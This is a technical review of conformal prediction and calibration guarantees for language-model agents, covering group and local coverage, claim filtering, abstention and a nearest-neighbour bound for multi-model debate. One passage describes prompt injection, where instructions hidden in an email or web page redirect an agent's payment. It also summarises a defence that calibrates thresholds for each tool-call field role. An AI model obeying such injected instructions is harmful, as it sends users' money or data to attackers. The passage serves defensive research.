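| 1 | 1,000 | 89% |
| 5 | 200 | 85% |
| 20 | 50 | 74% |

With 1,000 bins holding one case each, the bound would be 0.01% even where the answer was right.

Equal-width bins can waste most of the data. GPT-5.6 Sol's 123 answers about the financial documents all had confidence scores of 90 or above, so nine out of ten equal-width bins would have been empty. *Uniform-mass binning* avoids this by using a separate sample of scores to choose boundaries that put roughly equal numbers of cases in each bin. If an operator keeps marking cases until a bound looks good enough, the ordinary bounds are no longer valid. Gupta and colleagues provide somewhat wider bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously.

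A bin's certified success rate is an average over the queries in it. If the rate is 85%, every query may have an 85% chance of success, or half may have 100% and the other half 70%. Barber calls the average gap between a query's own probability and that of its bin the *blur*. Without repeats or further assumptions, we can't tell from the calibration data how large the blur is. A score that takes only a few distinct values isn't necessarily informative, either. The two-billion-parameter model stated 8 distinct confidence values, which would be easy to certify by counting but hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

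### What an operator can ask for instead

Bins are one example of a coarser condition. The operator can also ask for coverage within named groups or neighbourhoods of similar queries, as long as the collection of groups isn't too rich. Barber and colleagues consider coverage over every ball (all inputs within some distance of a centre) that contains at least a share $\delta$ of the queries. With $n$ cases, this is as hard as covering every subset of that size once the inputs have $2n+1$ or more coordinates, at least for methods whose guarantee extends to all exchangeable data. For 500 cases, an embedding reaches that threshold at 1,001 numbers.

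Another option is to condition only approximately on the new query, so that the guarantee applies to a weighted average over nearby queries. Barber suggests targeting a smoothed version of $\pi(x)$ in this way. Many calibration cases can then contribute to the estimate, but the smoothed value may differ from the probability that the particular answer is right.

A guarantee about that probability itself requires an assumption about how it varies. Strong assumptions make such a guarantee easy to obtain. Tibshirani and colleagues note that the textbook interval for linear regression has exact coverage at every input if the data follow a straight-line relationship with normally distributed noise of constant variance. Nearest-neighbour methods can use a weaker assumption of *smoothness*, for example that the probability changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance.

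Under that assumption, the average error of a nearest-neighbour estimate shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases and $d$ is the number of coordinates. Ignoring constants, 500 cases give 0.21 for two coordinates, such as vote share and margin, but 0.99 for an embedding of 1,000 numbers. This is a good reason to reduce a run to a few coordinates before looking for neighbours. Even then, the calibration data can't confirm the chosen limit on the rate of change.

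## Guarantees for groups and for neighbourhoods

Even without a smoothness assumption, calibration data can support coverage guarantees for groups the operator names in advance, and weaker ones for neighbourhoods of similar queries.

### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest method splits the calibration set by group and computes each group's threshold from its own cases. The rank argument then works inside the group. Given that a new query is hard, it's exchangeable with the hard calibration cases, so the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any place among theirs. Therefore

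$$\Pr\big(Y_{n+1}\in\mathcal C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1}\in G\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

for every group $G$. In the 95/45 example, this method would raise coverage on hard queries from 45% to at least 90%, and the sets for easy queries could shrink.

Small groups are difficult to calibrate. A 95% threshold requires at least 19 calibration cases in the group, since $\lceil 20 \times 0.95\rceil = 19$. With fewer, the prediction sets must contain every possible answer. Even with 19, the threshold is the largest score, and if the cases are independent, about 13.5% of calibration sets ($0.9^{19}$) give coverage below 90%.

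An agent's tool calls show why groups matter. A tool call is a structured request, such as an email with a recipient, a body and attachments. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, for example to redirect a payment. The text of an incoming email may influence the body of a reply, but it shouldn't determine which account receives a payment. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) therefore sorts the fields of a tool call into roles, including *target* (recipients and accounts), *credential*, *command* and *content*. Each role has its own limit on the share of fields that an attacker changed and the system let through. Every field gets a score that compares its similarity to untrusted text with its similarity to the user's request, and conformal risk control sets a threshold on that score for each role.

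A single budget for all fields protects targets poorly. Targets make up about 12% of the fields, so a 1% overall budget could let attackers change about 8% of them (1%/0.12). On InjecAgent, a benchmark of these attacks, a 10% overall budget kept violations to 2.9% of all fields, but every attacked target got through.

Each separate budget needs enough calibration cases of its own. As described earlier for conformal risk control, a 1% budget needs at least 99. Rahman and colleagues had 145 to 531 target fields per model but only 0 to 22 credential fields, so they pooled credentials with targets and commands. The pooled guarantee only loosely limits changes to credentials. If credentials were a tenth of the pool, a 1% budget would allow attackers to change 10% of them. The roughly 91 credential fields from all six models could support a limit of about 3% with 95% confidence, while a 1% limit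 would need about 300 fields.

The protection was also expensive. Without any defence, attacks succeeded in 39.7% of attacked runs and the agents completed 35.1% of their tasks. With separate budgets no attack succeeded, but the agents completed only 9.9% of tasks if the system rejected flagged calls, or 25.2% if it replaced flagged fields with trusted values. A simpler fixed threshold let 2.1% of attacks through and kept 27.2% and 32.3% of tasks. (These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so the agents had no chance to replan after a rejection.)

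Most of the robustness seems to come from separating the roles rather than from the conformal step. When Rahman and colleagues applied thresholds unchanged to new models and attacks, both fixed and conformal thresholds for each role stayed within a 2% budget in all eight conditions. The conformal step helped after recalibration on the new conditions, where conformal thresholds met the budget in 97.5% of cases, compared with 89.4% for fixed thresholds.

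The budget is a percentage of all fields, including those nobody attacked, so if attackers target only 1% of recipient fields, a 1% budget is met even when every attack succeeds. Calibrating on attacked fields alone avoids this problem. Several fields in one run may also go wrong together, so the number of fields can overstate the amount of evidence. Rahman and colleagues suggest using one randomly chosen field per role from each run, though their main results use all the fields.

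### Overlapping groups and reweighted queries

A refund request can be both in Spanish and for a large amount. Separate calibration would then require a threshold for every combination of features, and ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations. The operator could instead use the most lenient threshold among the groups a query belongs to, which is valid but makes the sets larger than necessary.

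Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, fit one threshold function for all the groups together. They start from the *pinball loss* of a threshold $\theta$ for a score $S$:

$$\ell(\theta,S)=\max\big\{(1-\alpha)(S-\theta),\;\alpha(\theta-S)\big\}.$$

When $\theta$ rises slightly, the pinball loss falls by $1-\alpha$ times the increase for each score above $\theta$ and rises by $\alpha$ times the increase for each score below it. These changes balance, and the total loss is smallest, when a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores lie below $\theta$. Minimising the pinball loss is therefore another way to find the usual conformal threshold.

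*Quantile regression* lets the threshold depend on the query. For the refund agent it could be

$$g(x)=b_0+b_1\,\mathbf 1\{x\text{ is in Spanish}\}+b_2\,\mathbf 1\{x\text{ is a large refund}\}.$$

Changing $b_1$ moves the threshold only for Spanish queries, so at the best fit the two effects must balance among those queries alone. With $\alpha=0.1$, about 90% of their scores lie below the threshold. The same is true of large refunds because of $b_2$, and of all queries together because of $b_0$, even though the groups overlap.

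The fit must include the new case and treat it like the calibration cases, but the operator doesn't know its right answer. The method therefore takes each candidate answer in turn, adds its score to the data, and fits $g$. It keeps the candidate if its score is no higher than the fitted threshold. When the candidate is the right answer, all $n+1$ cases are exchangeable and the fit treats them alike, so the new case's score is no more likely to exceed the threshold than that of any other case in its group.

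For a collection of $m$ groups this gives

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;\Pr\big(Y_{n+1}\in\mathcal C(X_{n+1})\mid X_{n+1}\in G\big)\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{m}{(n+1)\Pr(X_{n+1}\in G)},$$

where the upper limit requires scores without ties. With 999 calibration cases and five groups, coverage exceeds the target by at most 2.5 points in a group that makes up a fifth of the queries. For a group that makes up 2%, the allowance is 25 points, so with a 90% target the sets could contain nearly everything. Leaving the new case out of the fit is simpler but riskier. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, ordinary quantile regression fell noticeably below the target when there were 5 to 10 coefficients per 100 cases.

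Coverage also stays at or above the target when the mix of queries changes, provided the change amounts to reweighting the queries by a non-negative function of the same form as $g$. With one group for hard queries and one for easy queries, this includes every possible mix of the two. For the reweighting method described earlier, the operator must know how the mix has changed, but here the operator only has to list in advance the features along which it might change. Neither method helps if the model itself is updated.

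To get close to conditional coverage, one could add a smooth bump around every possible query. The fitted function would then have as many coefficients as there are cases, so it could pass through any score and the method would return every answer. Gibbs and colleagues prevent this by penalising complicated functions. Coverage in a region can then miss the target, though they can estimate by how much. The sets may also be large. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that this method's sets were significantly larger than optimal in its experiments, partly because the guarantee is stronger.

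*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) uses the threshold function to filter false claims out of a model's response. It builds on Mohri and Hashimoto's method, which splits the response into claims, gives each a confidence score, and removes those below a threshold. The score of a calibration response is the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims. Split conformal prediction then guarantees that, say, 90% of filtered responses contain no false claims, on average over prompts. Cherian and colleagues found that the actual rate was substantially lower for subjects that were probably rare in the model's training data.

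A fixed 90% level also removes a lot of text. When they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often someone needs a shingles vaccine, the filter deleted nearly the whole answer at 90% but kept nearly all of it at 63%. Their method therefore chooses a level for each prompt, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports that level with the response. The reported levels ranged from about 50% to 85%. They prove that these levels are calibrated within the groups that the operator names. For example, among medical questions with a reported level between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% of the filtered responses contain no false claims. An operator could use the level in a rule for deferring, but it's still an average over similar prompts. They also found empirically that combining four confidence scores raised the average share of claims kept at a fixed 90% level from 24% to 39%.

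Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, set a target that takes account of how unevenly the misses are spread. They treat the miss rate as a function of the query, smooth it over groups or neighbourhoods, and limit its root mean square instead of its average. In the 95/45 example the miss rates are 5% and 55%. Their average is exactly 10%, but the root mean square is

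$$\sqrt{0.9\times0.05^2+0.1\times0.55^2}\approx 18\%,$$

so those sets would fail a 10% target. If the root mean square is at most 10%, no more than a ninth of the neighbourhoods, by weight, can have a miss rate of 30% or higher. A 10% average would allow a third. Lee and Ren's procedure meets its target exactly, without assumptions about the distribution, but the target doesn't identify which neighbourhoods are the bad ones. They tested it on simulated data and on one dataset about abalone, so its value for language models is unknown.

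### Weighting nearby cases

Groups require the operator to know in advance which differences matter. *Localized conformal prediction*, which Guan introduced in 2023, instead gives more weight to calibration cases near the new query. A *kernel* $H(x,x')$ measures closeness, for example as 1 within some distance $h$ and 0 beyond it. Write $k_i$ for the closeness of calibration case $i$ to the new query, and $k_{n+1}$ for the new query's closeness to itself. The threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

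$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n} k_i\,\mathbf 1\{S_i\le q\}}{k_1+\dots+k_{n+1}}\ge1-\alpha.$$

This can lose even marginal coverage. Suppose that the state is a single number. Easy queries, 84% of the total, have state 0, and their right answers all score 1. Hard queries have state $-1$ or $+1$, with 8% of the total at each, and their right answers all score 2. The kernel includes all cases within distance 1, and the calibration set is very large. The neighbours of a hard query at $+1$ are the easy queries and the hard queries at $+1$, so only 8/92, or 8.7%, of them are hard. The 90% threshold is then 1, so the set misses the right answer. The same happens at $-1$, so overall coverage is 84%. With more dimensions, more small clusters of hard queries can fit around the easy ones, and coverage can fall much further.

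Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, explain what went wrong. The threshold is valid for a case drawn at random from the query's neighbourhood, but the query is always at the centre of that neighbourhood. Guan's full method adjusts the level $1-\alpha$ to restore marginal coverage. Local coverage also improves in experiments, but the proof of local coverage requires a smoothness assumption.

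Hore and Barber's own solution is to draw a random point $\tilde X$ near the query and centre the weights on that point instead of on the query. In the example, the centre for a query at $+1$ would be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the centre for any other query would likewise be its own state or one of the two next to it.

| Centre | Calibration cases within reach | Share hard | Threshold | Coverage given this centre |
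|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 16% | 2 | 100% |
| −1 or 1 | Easy and one hard cluster | 8.7% | 1 | 91.3% |
| −2 or 2 | One hard cluster | 100% | 2 | 100% |

Coverage is now above 90% for every centre, and 94.7% overall. The general proof works the same way. Queries near a centre are more likely to produce it, so by Bayes' rule, conditioning on the centre reweights the new query's distribution by $H(x,\tilde X)$. The calibration cases have the same weights, so the reweighting method from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) applies. The operator knows the likelihood ratio this method needs because the random draw of the centre created the shift.

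The guarantee is conditional on the random centre, not on the query. In the example, a hard query draws the bad centre a third of the time, so coverage on hard queries is only 67%. Two identical queries can also get different prediction sets, so whether an agent acts may depend on which centre is drawn.

Hore and Barber do derive a guarantee for fixed neighbourhoods. For the ball $B$ of radius $r$ around any point, and a kernel that reaches distance $h$, coverage among queries in the ball is at least

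$$1-\alpha-\frac{\Pr(X\text{ is in } B\text{ and within }2h\text{ of its edge})}{\Pr(X\text{ is in }B)}.$$

The loss comes from queries near the edge, whose centres may draw on cases outside the ball. If queries are spread evenly over $d$ coordinates, the loss is $1-(1-2h/r)^d$. With two coordinates and $h=r/20$, the loss is 19 points, so a 90% target guarantees only 71%. With $h=r/100$ the guarantee rises to 86%, but the kernel reaches only a ten-thousandth of the cases in the ball. A finite 90% threshold needs at least nine cases within reach, which takes about 90,000 calibration cases in the ball. For an embedding of 1,000 numbers and $h=r/100$, the loss is nearly 100 points, so nothing is guaranteed.

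These are lower limits, and actual coverage may be much better. They don't guarantee good coverage at the query itself, though it is reasonable to hope for if the distribution of scores changes slowly between nearby queries, which is the smoothness assumption again.

### Versions for language models

Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, apply local weights to each token a model generates. They store the model's internal state and the nonconformity score of the correct next token at every position in a set of reference texts. During generation, they find the 100 stored states closest to the current one and compute a threshold from the scores stored with them, giving closer states more weight. The model then samples its next token from the set of tokens the threshold allows.

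Ulmer and colleagues cite the coverage bound for non-exchangeable data, but acknowledge two problems with applying it to their method. The bound subtracts unknown distances from the target coverage, and its proof requires weights that don't depend on the data, whereas their weights depend on distances between states. So they haven't proved any particular level of coverage, and the case for the method is empirical.

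With squared distance as the measure of closeness, coverage fell short of the 90% target for translation into English, at 83% to 89%, and exceeded it for general text, at 94% to 95%. On German-to-English translation with the smaller of two models, the sets contained 17% of the vocabulary on average. An earlier conformal method, which groups positions by how spread out the model's probabilities are, needed 94% of the vocabulary and covered more than 99% of tokens. On general text, however, ordinary *nucleus sampling*, which keeps the most likely tokens up to a fixed total probability, reached 89% coverage with only 5% of the vocabulary. Coverage here is how often the set contains the next token of a reference text. High coverage of individual tokens doesn't establish that an agent's finished answer is right, which is what its operator wants to know.

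Sets of sampled answers can't cover questions for which the model produced no right sample. Mouzouni encountered this limit, and *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls it the *matchability ceiling*. It applies within groups too. If a model produces no right sample on 30% of hard queries, sets of its samples can cover at most 70% of those queries, however the calibration cases are weighted.

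When the possible labels form a fixed list, the operator can use clusters instead of individual neighbours. Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2026), in *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage*, group embeddings into clusters and use part of the calibration data to count how often each label occurs in each cluster. For a new case, they average the label frequencies of nearby clusters and mix in the classifier's own probabilities, relying more on the classifier when the clusters are small or none is clearly closest. Split conformal prediction on the remaining calibration data then sets one threshold. They avoid individual neighbours because distances in a high-dimensional space become nearly equal, so weights based on distance hardly distinguish near cases from far ones.

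Lavi and colleagues prove marginal coverage. They also prove coverage within every region, but only if the mixed frequencies equal the true probability of each label for every input. An operator who already knew those probabilities would have little need for a calibration set. In practice, the method helps more labels reach their target coverage. It was best on this measure in 15 of 16 comparisons on three image datasets and one set of scientific abstracts. It might suit an agent that sorts requests into a fixed set of categories, but the experiments didn't test generated answers.

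*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding directly whether the model should answer. The method measures how strongly the layers that store factual knowledge change the model's internal representation of the question, how far they rotate it, and whether the change follows the usual direction. It uses these measurements to adjust the model's confidence, and the model answers if its uncertainty is below a calibrated threshold. On average across six datasets, 75.0% of the answers it gave were correct, the highest rate among the methods compared.

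Xu and colleagues prove that the model will answer at least the chosen share of queries, $1-\alpha$, on average over calibration sets. They also claim a lower bound on accuracy among the answered queries. Suppose that $c$ of the $n$ calibration answers are right and that $a$ of those $c$ fall below the uncertainty threshold. Their bound then works out as

$$\frac{a}{c+1}\cdot\frac{c}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha+1/(n+1)}.$$

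The derivation treats $c/n$, the accuracy on the calibration set, as the model's true accuracy, so the bound is almost the same as the observed accuracy among answered calibration cases. Suppose there are 500 calibration cases, a 50% answering rate, and 300 right answers overall. If 188 of the 251 answered cases are right, the observed accuracy is 74.9% and the bound is 74.7%. Because the bound is so close to the observed accuracy, it will be too high for nearly half of all calibration sets, as Mouzouni's reliability level is.

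In a test with a small Gemma model on one question-answering dataset, measured accuracy stayed above the bound over a wide range of thresholds. This result is encouraging but doesn't fix the proof. For 188 right answers out of 251, an exact binomial lower bound on accuracy would be about 70%. That bound would still apply only to average accuracy over all answered queries, because the geometric measurements affect which queries the model answers but don't guarantee accuracy for each one.

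## The nearest-neighbour lower bound on correctness

Wang and colleagues accept extra assumptions in order to bound the chance that the current answer is right, given the state of the run that produced it. Their system checks this bound after each round of a debate to decide whether the answer is reliable enough to act on.

### From a debate to a bound

The same three models debate as in *From Debate to Decision*, again for up to four rounds. After each round, the system reduces the debate to a state of two numbers, the leading option's average probability and its margin over the runner-up. If the averages are 90% for A, 6% for B and 4% for C, the state is (0.90, 0.84).

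An appendix to the paper describes plain votes instead of probabilities. With three voters, only three states would be possible: all agree, two against one, or all different. An operator could then count successes in each state and wouldn't need neighbours. But the results fit averaged probabilities better. On LogiQA, a set of logical reasoning questions, the models agreed in 94% of debates, but the leading option's confidence reached 90% in only 33%. With plain votes, the two figures would be equal.

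To build the calibration set, the operator runs all four rounds on past questions and marks the answer from each round right or wrong. Each of the two state numbers is then converted to its percentile in the training data, so that distances don't depend on how the raw values happen to bunch together. For a new debate with state $u$, the system finds the $k$ nearest calibration states from the same round and computes

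$$L_k(u) = \hat q_k(u) - b_k(u) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(T|\mathcal K|/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

Here $\hat q_k(u)$ is the share of those neighbours that were right. The bias envelope $b_k(u)$, estimated on separate cases, is an assumed limit on how much more reliable the neighbours are than the case at hand. The last term, the *sampling penalty*, allows for luck in the neighbours' outcomes. It depends on the number of rounds ($T = 4$), the number of values of $k$ the system tries ($|\mathcal K| = 3$), and a failure probability $\delta$, which the researchers set to 3%.

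The system computes the bound for $k = 128$, 256 and 512 and keeps the highest. If that is at least $1-\alpha$, it acts on the current answer. Otherwise the debate continues, and if no round reaches the threshold, the system defers. Here is an invented example for one state:

| $k$ | Neighbours right | Success rate | Bias envelope | Sampling penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 127 | 99.2% | 0.3 | 15.3 | 83.6% |
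| 256 | 253 | 98.8% | 0.5 | 10.8 | 87.5% |
| 512 | 502 | 98.0% | 1.0 | 7.6 | 89.4% |

The smallest neighbourhood has the highest success rate but the lowest bound, because 128 cases are weak evidence. The system would use 89.4%, which meets a threshold of 85% but not one of 90%.

### Why the bound holds

Take one round and one value of $k$, and suppose we know every state but none of the outcomes. The states alone determine which $k$ cases are the neighbours. The neighbours' outcomes are still independent, and the neighbour with state $U_i$ is right with probability $q(U_i)$. Let $\mu$ be the average of these probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed success rate is much higher than $\mu$:

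$$\Pr(\hat q_k > \mu + c) \le e^{-2kc^2}.$$

There are 12 combinations of round and $k$, so each gets a twelfth of $\delta$, or 0.25%. Setting the right side equal to $\delta/12$ and solving for $c$ gives the sampling penalty, $c_k$.

The bias envelope connects the neighbours to the new case. The assumption needed here is that $\mu \le q(u) + b_k(u)$. So unless the neighbours were luckier than the penalty allows,

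$$L_k(u) = \hat q_k - b_k(u) - c_k \;\le\; \mu - b_k(u) \;\le\; q(u).$$

Each of the 12 bounds is too high with probability at most 0.25%. By the union bound, the chance that any of them is too high is at most 3%, even though they all reuse the same calibration debates. When none is too high, the highest one is valid, whichever round the system stops in. This improves on the conformal guarantee in *From Debate to Decision*, which covers only a round chosen in advance.

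The proof requires independent draws from one source, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. It also requires the operator to choose the neighbours without looking at their outcomes. If an operator tried several distance measures and kept the one with the most successful neighbourhoods, the choice would favour lucky results, and the penalty doesn't correct for that.

The 3% is an average over calibration sets and new debates. With a particular calibration set, the bounds may fail more often, although they can fail on 30% or more of new debates for at most one set in ten. The failures are also likely to be concentrated among the cases where the system acts, because a bound that is too high is more likely to pass the threshold.

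### The three-part budget

The system can act wrongly in two ways. It may act after one of the bounds has failed, which has probability at most $\delta$. Or it may act while all the bounds are valid, in which case $q(u) \ge L_k(u) \ge 1-\alpha$ for the $k$ it used, so the chance of error given the state is at most $\alpha$. The full history of the debate may make the answer less reliable than the state suggests, and a third number, $\varepsilon$, is an assumed limit on this difference. Writing $a$ for the automation rate, we get

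$$\Pr(\text{acts and is wrong}) \;\le\; \delta + (\alpha+\varepsilon)\,a \;\le\; \delta+\alpha+\varepsilon = \beta.$$

The wrong-action budget $\beta$ has three parts: $\delta$ for failures of calibration, $\alpha$ for the error that remains even when the bound is right, and $\varepsilon$ for the representation gap. By default, Wang and colleagues reserve 3 percentage points for $\delta$ and 2 for $\varepsilon$, which leaves $\alpha = \beta - 5$ points. With a 15% budget, $\alpha$ is 10%, so the system acts only when its lower bound on correctness is at least 90%.

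Dividing the first inequality by the automation rate gives a guarantee on the cases in which the system acts:

$$\text{acted-on accuracy} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\varepsilon-\frac{\delta}{a}.$$

The last term can be large when the system rarely acts. If it acts on 10% of cases, a $\delta$ of 3% lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 30 percentage points.

### What the sampling penalty costs

The penalty depends only on $k$ and the settings, so it sets a ceiling on the bound. The ceiling applies even if every neighbour was right and the bias envelope is zero:

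| $k$ | Sampling penalty | Highest possible bound |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.153 | 84.7% |
| 256 | 0.108 | 89.2% |
| 512 | 0.076 | 92.4% |

With a 10% budget the threshold is 95%, so the system can never act, even if its panel of models never makes a mistake. The researchers report zero automation at this budget and explain that $\alpha$ is too small for any dataset to be certified. With the default settings, the smallest budget that allows any action is about 12.7%, whereas conformal risk control can work with a 1% budget.

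With a 15% budget, only $k = 512$ can reach the 90% threshold, and only if at most 12 of the 512 neighbours were wrong. Trying three values of $k$ has no benefit at this budget and slightly increases the penalty. This probably explains why a version that always used 512 neighbours acted on 33.2% of MMLU-Pro questions, while the standard version acted on 29.8%. Their actions were almost equally accurate, at 97.9% and 98.0%.

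A neighbourhood of 512 isn't very local unless the calibration set is large. BIG-Bench Hard has 2,395 questions. Half are used for testing and a fifth of the rest for estimating the bias envelope, which leaves about 960 debates to search for neighbours, so the nearest 512 make up more than half of the pool. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, leaves only about 220, so 128 is the only one of the three neighbourhood sizes that can be used. In a separate test on MMLU-Pro, reducing the pool of possible neighbours from 5,319 to 1,329 cut automation from 26.8% to 0.1%.

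Much of this cost comes from the choice of inequality. Hoeffding's penalty is the same whether half the neighbours were right or all of them, although a perfect record leaves much less room for luck. To certify 99% correctness, the penalty must be at most 0.01, so even with no mistakes and no bias the system needs

$$k \ge \frac{\ln 400}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 30{,}000$$

neighbours. An exact binomial bound needs about 600. If the neighbours' average chance of success is $\mu$, the chance that all $k$ are right is at most $\mu^k$, even when their individual chances differ. For $\mu = 0.99$ this falls to 0.25% at $k \approx 596$.

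The difference is also large when some neighbours were wrong. For the 502 right answers out of 512 in the earlier example, the exact bound is about 95.6%, a penalty of 2.4 points instead of 7.6. Subtracting the bias envelope gives a lower bound of 94.6%, which passes a 90% threshold. The researchers mention a penalty that accounts for the variance of the outcomes, and call the gain from it modest. In this example, that penalty would be 5.3 points. The exact bound would have given a larger gain without adding any assumptions.

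### Results on six benchmarks

The main experiments average results over ten random splits of each benchmark. ARC is a set of school-level science questions. The second column shows how often the models were wrong after the last round, which is the wrong-action rate of a system that always waits until then to act and never defers.

| Benchmark | Last-round error | Budget $\beta$ | Automation rate | Acted-on accuracy | Wrong-action rate |
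|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| ARC | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 9.4% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% |

On the first four benchmarks, the system acted on a subset of questions that the models answered much more accurately than they did the full set. It also saved model calls, using an average of 2.2 rounds on MMLU-Pro. A version that computed the bound only after the fourth round did about equally well there, with 69.1% automation and 94.4% accuracy.

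The researchers treat GPQA and MuSR as stress tests because both are hard and have few questions. On MuSR, the system deferred on every question in eight of the ten splits. On GPQA, it acted on more than half the questions and got about one in six of those wrong, so the abstract's statement that the method defers on the stress-test datasets "rather than forcing unreliable automation" doesn't describe GPQA well.

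The neighbours don't seem to find better cases than a simple threshold does. Wang and colleagues took two comparison rules and tuned each one on training data to act about as often as their own. One uses the leading option's confidence and the other uses a trained predictor of correctness. The table shows acted-on accuracy:

| Benchmark | Target automation | Nearest neighbours | Tuned confidence | Tuned predictor |
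|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 71.1% | 93.9% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.4% | 96.4% | 96.5% | 96.6% |
| ARC | 75.5% | 97.1% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| LogiQA | 27.9% | 88.9% | 88.5% | 90.5% |

The largest difference is 1.6 points, in favour of the trained predictor. On ARC the predictor missed its target and acted on 85.3% of questions, so it automated ten points more, with accuracy 0.3 points lower. Differences this small are about what I'd expect from the design, because a state made of the leading probability and its margin contains little that a confidence threshold doesn't already use.

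The researchers reply that they never aimed to beat tuned thresholds. Tuning requires a separate search for each task, and in this comparison the search also had a target automation rate. Before deployment, their procedure instead turns a budget that the user declares into a rule for acting. That would be useful, but conformal risk control also turns a declared budget into a threshold in advance, and it assumes only exchangeability. The nearest-neighbour method adds a claim about each state, which depends on the bias envelope.

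### Budgets that are hard to exceed

In the main experiments, the researchers set the budgets themselves instead of having users declare them. For each benchmark, they multiplied the last-round error by factors between 0.25 and 5 and tried the resulting budgets on training data. They kept the factor that gave the most automation while wrong actions used at most a tenth of the budget. The bounds still hold, because their validity doesn't depend on the threshold the system compares them with. But the selection rule aimed for 10% or less, which largely explains the headline result that the method uses only 9–12% of its budget on the first four benchmarks.

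Every budget is also higher than the last-round error, so a system that never deferred would meet them all. It would be wrong on 16% of MMLU-Pro questions, where the budget is 38%, and on 5% of ARC questions, where the budget is 22%. On GPQA, a system could meet the 77% budget by guessing at random among the four options, which would be wrong 75% of the time. Staying within these budgets is therefore very weak evidence that the method controls risk.

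The same problem affects the comparison with other rules. Conformal risk control acted on every MMLU-Pro question in the first round and was wrong on 20.1% of them. The paper counts this against conformal risk control, which used 53% of the 38% error budget, while the nearest-neighbour method used 12%. But the researchers tuned the comparison rules to act as often as possible within the budget, and a 38% budget allowed conformal risk control to act on every question. A user who finds 20.1% too high would need to declare a smaller budget.

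The guarantee on acted-on accuracy is weak at these budgets too. For MMLU-Pro, $\alpha$ is 33%, and the formula gives

$$1 - 0.33 - 0.02 - \frac{0.03}{0.711} \approx 61\%.$$

Always acting after the last round gives 84% accuracy without any calibration.

### Results with a fixed budget

The researchers also ran the method with the same budget on every benchmark, which is a more informative test. The table shows automation rates, with acted-on accuracy in brackets:

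| Budget | Threshold | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard | ARC | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 90% | 29.8% (98.0%) | 74.9% (98.5%) | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 85% | 48.8% (96.8%) | 80.3% (97.5%) | 74.4% (96.9%) | 0% |
| 30% | 75% | 64.1% (95.2%) | 84.0% (96.7%) | 97.3% (96.1%) | 22.2% (89.5%) |

With the nearest-neighbour rule, the system never acted on GPQA or MuSR at any of these budgets. The most useful result is for MMLU-Pro at a 15% budget, because always acting would be wrong on 15.7% of questions, just over the budget. The nearest-neighbour rule was wrong on only 0.6% of all questions, but it deferred on 70% of them. At the same budget, conformal risk control acted on 97.6% of questions with 84.8% accuracy. It was wrong on 14.8% of all questions, just within the budget, so it is the better choice for a user who wants as much automation as the budget allows. The nearest-neighbour rule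 suits a user who wants each action to be reliable and has enough reviewers to handle the deferred questions.

ARC is the easiest of the six benchmarks. Acting on every ARC question would be wrong less than 5% of the time, yet with a 15% budget the method defers on all of them. The bias envelope is a more likely cause than ARC's low error rate, which is the paper's explanation. A version without the envelope acted on 32.6% of ARC questions with 97.6% accuracy. The paper says the low error rate pushes the threshold close to 100%, but at a fixed budget the threshold is 90% on every benchmark.

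Some of the paper's figures for the bound can't be right. A breakdown of the bound's typical components lists sampling penalties of 0.05 for MMLU-Pro and LogiQA and 0.06 for BIG-Bench Hard, but with at most 512 neighbours the penalty can't be below 0.076. A penalty of 0.05 would require about 1,200 neighbours. The same breakdown gives thresholds of 88% for MMLU-Pro and 81% for GPQA, while the budgets in the main experiments imply 67% and 28%.

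The automation rates do agree with the formula, so the mistake may be confined to the breakdown. When the researchers raised $\delta$ from 3% to 5% and kept the budget at 15%, the threshold rose to 92%, just under the new ceiling of 92.7%. Automation on MMLU-Pro fell from 29.8% to 2.4%, as one would expect if almost no neighbourhood comes that close to the ceiling.

Even at a 15% budget, the guarantee is far below the observed performance. For MMLU-Pro it promises an acted-on accuracy of at least

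$$1-0.10-0.02-\frac{0.03}{0.298} \approx 78\%,$$

and the observed figure was 98.0%. For BIG-Bench Hard the figures are 84% and 98.5%. The good results therefore don't come from the theorem, which would still hold if one action in five on MMLU-Pro were wrong.

An operator can get a stronger guarantee of accuracy on the questions the system acts on by auditing the finished rule. At that budget, the system acts on about 1,240 of the 4,156 MMLU-Pro test questions in each split. With 98% of those answers right, an exact binomial bound would certify about 97% accuracy at 95% confidence, without a bias envelope or a limit on the representation gap. But this figure is an average over everything the system acts on, and accuracy could be much lower in some states. The nearest-neighbour bound is meant to rule this out for each state, but whether it does depends on the bias envelope.

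## Local bias: when neighbours differ from the case at hand

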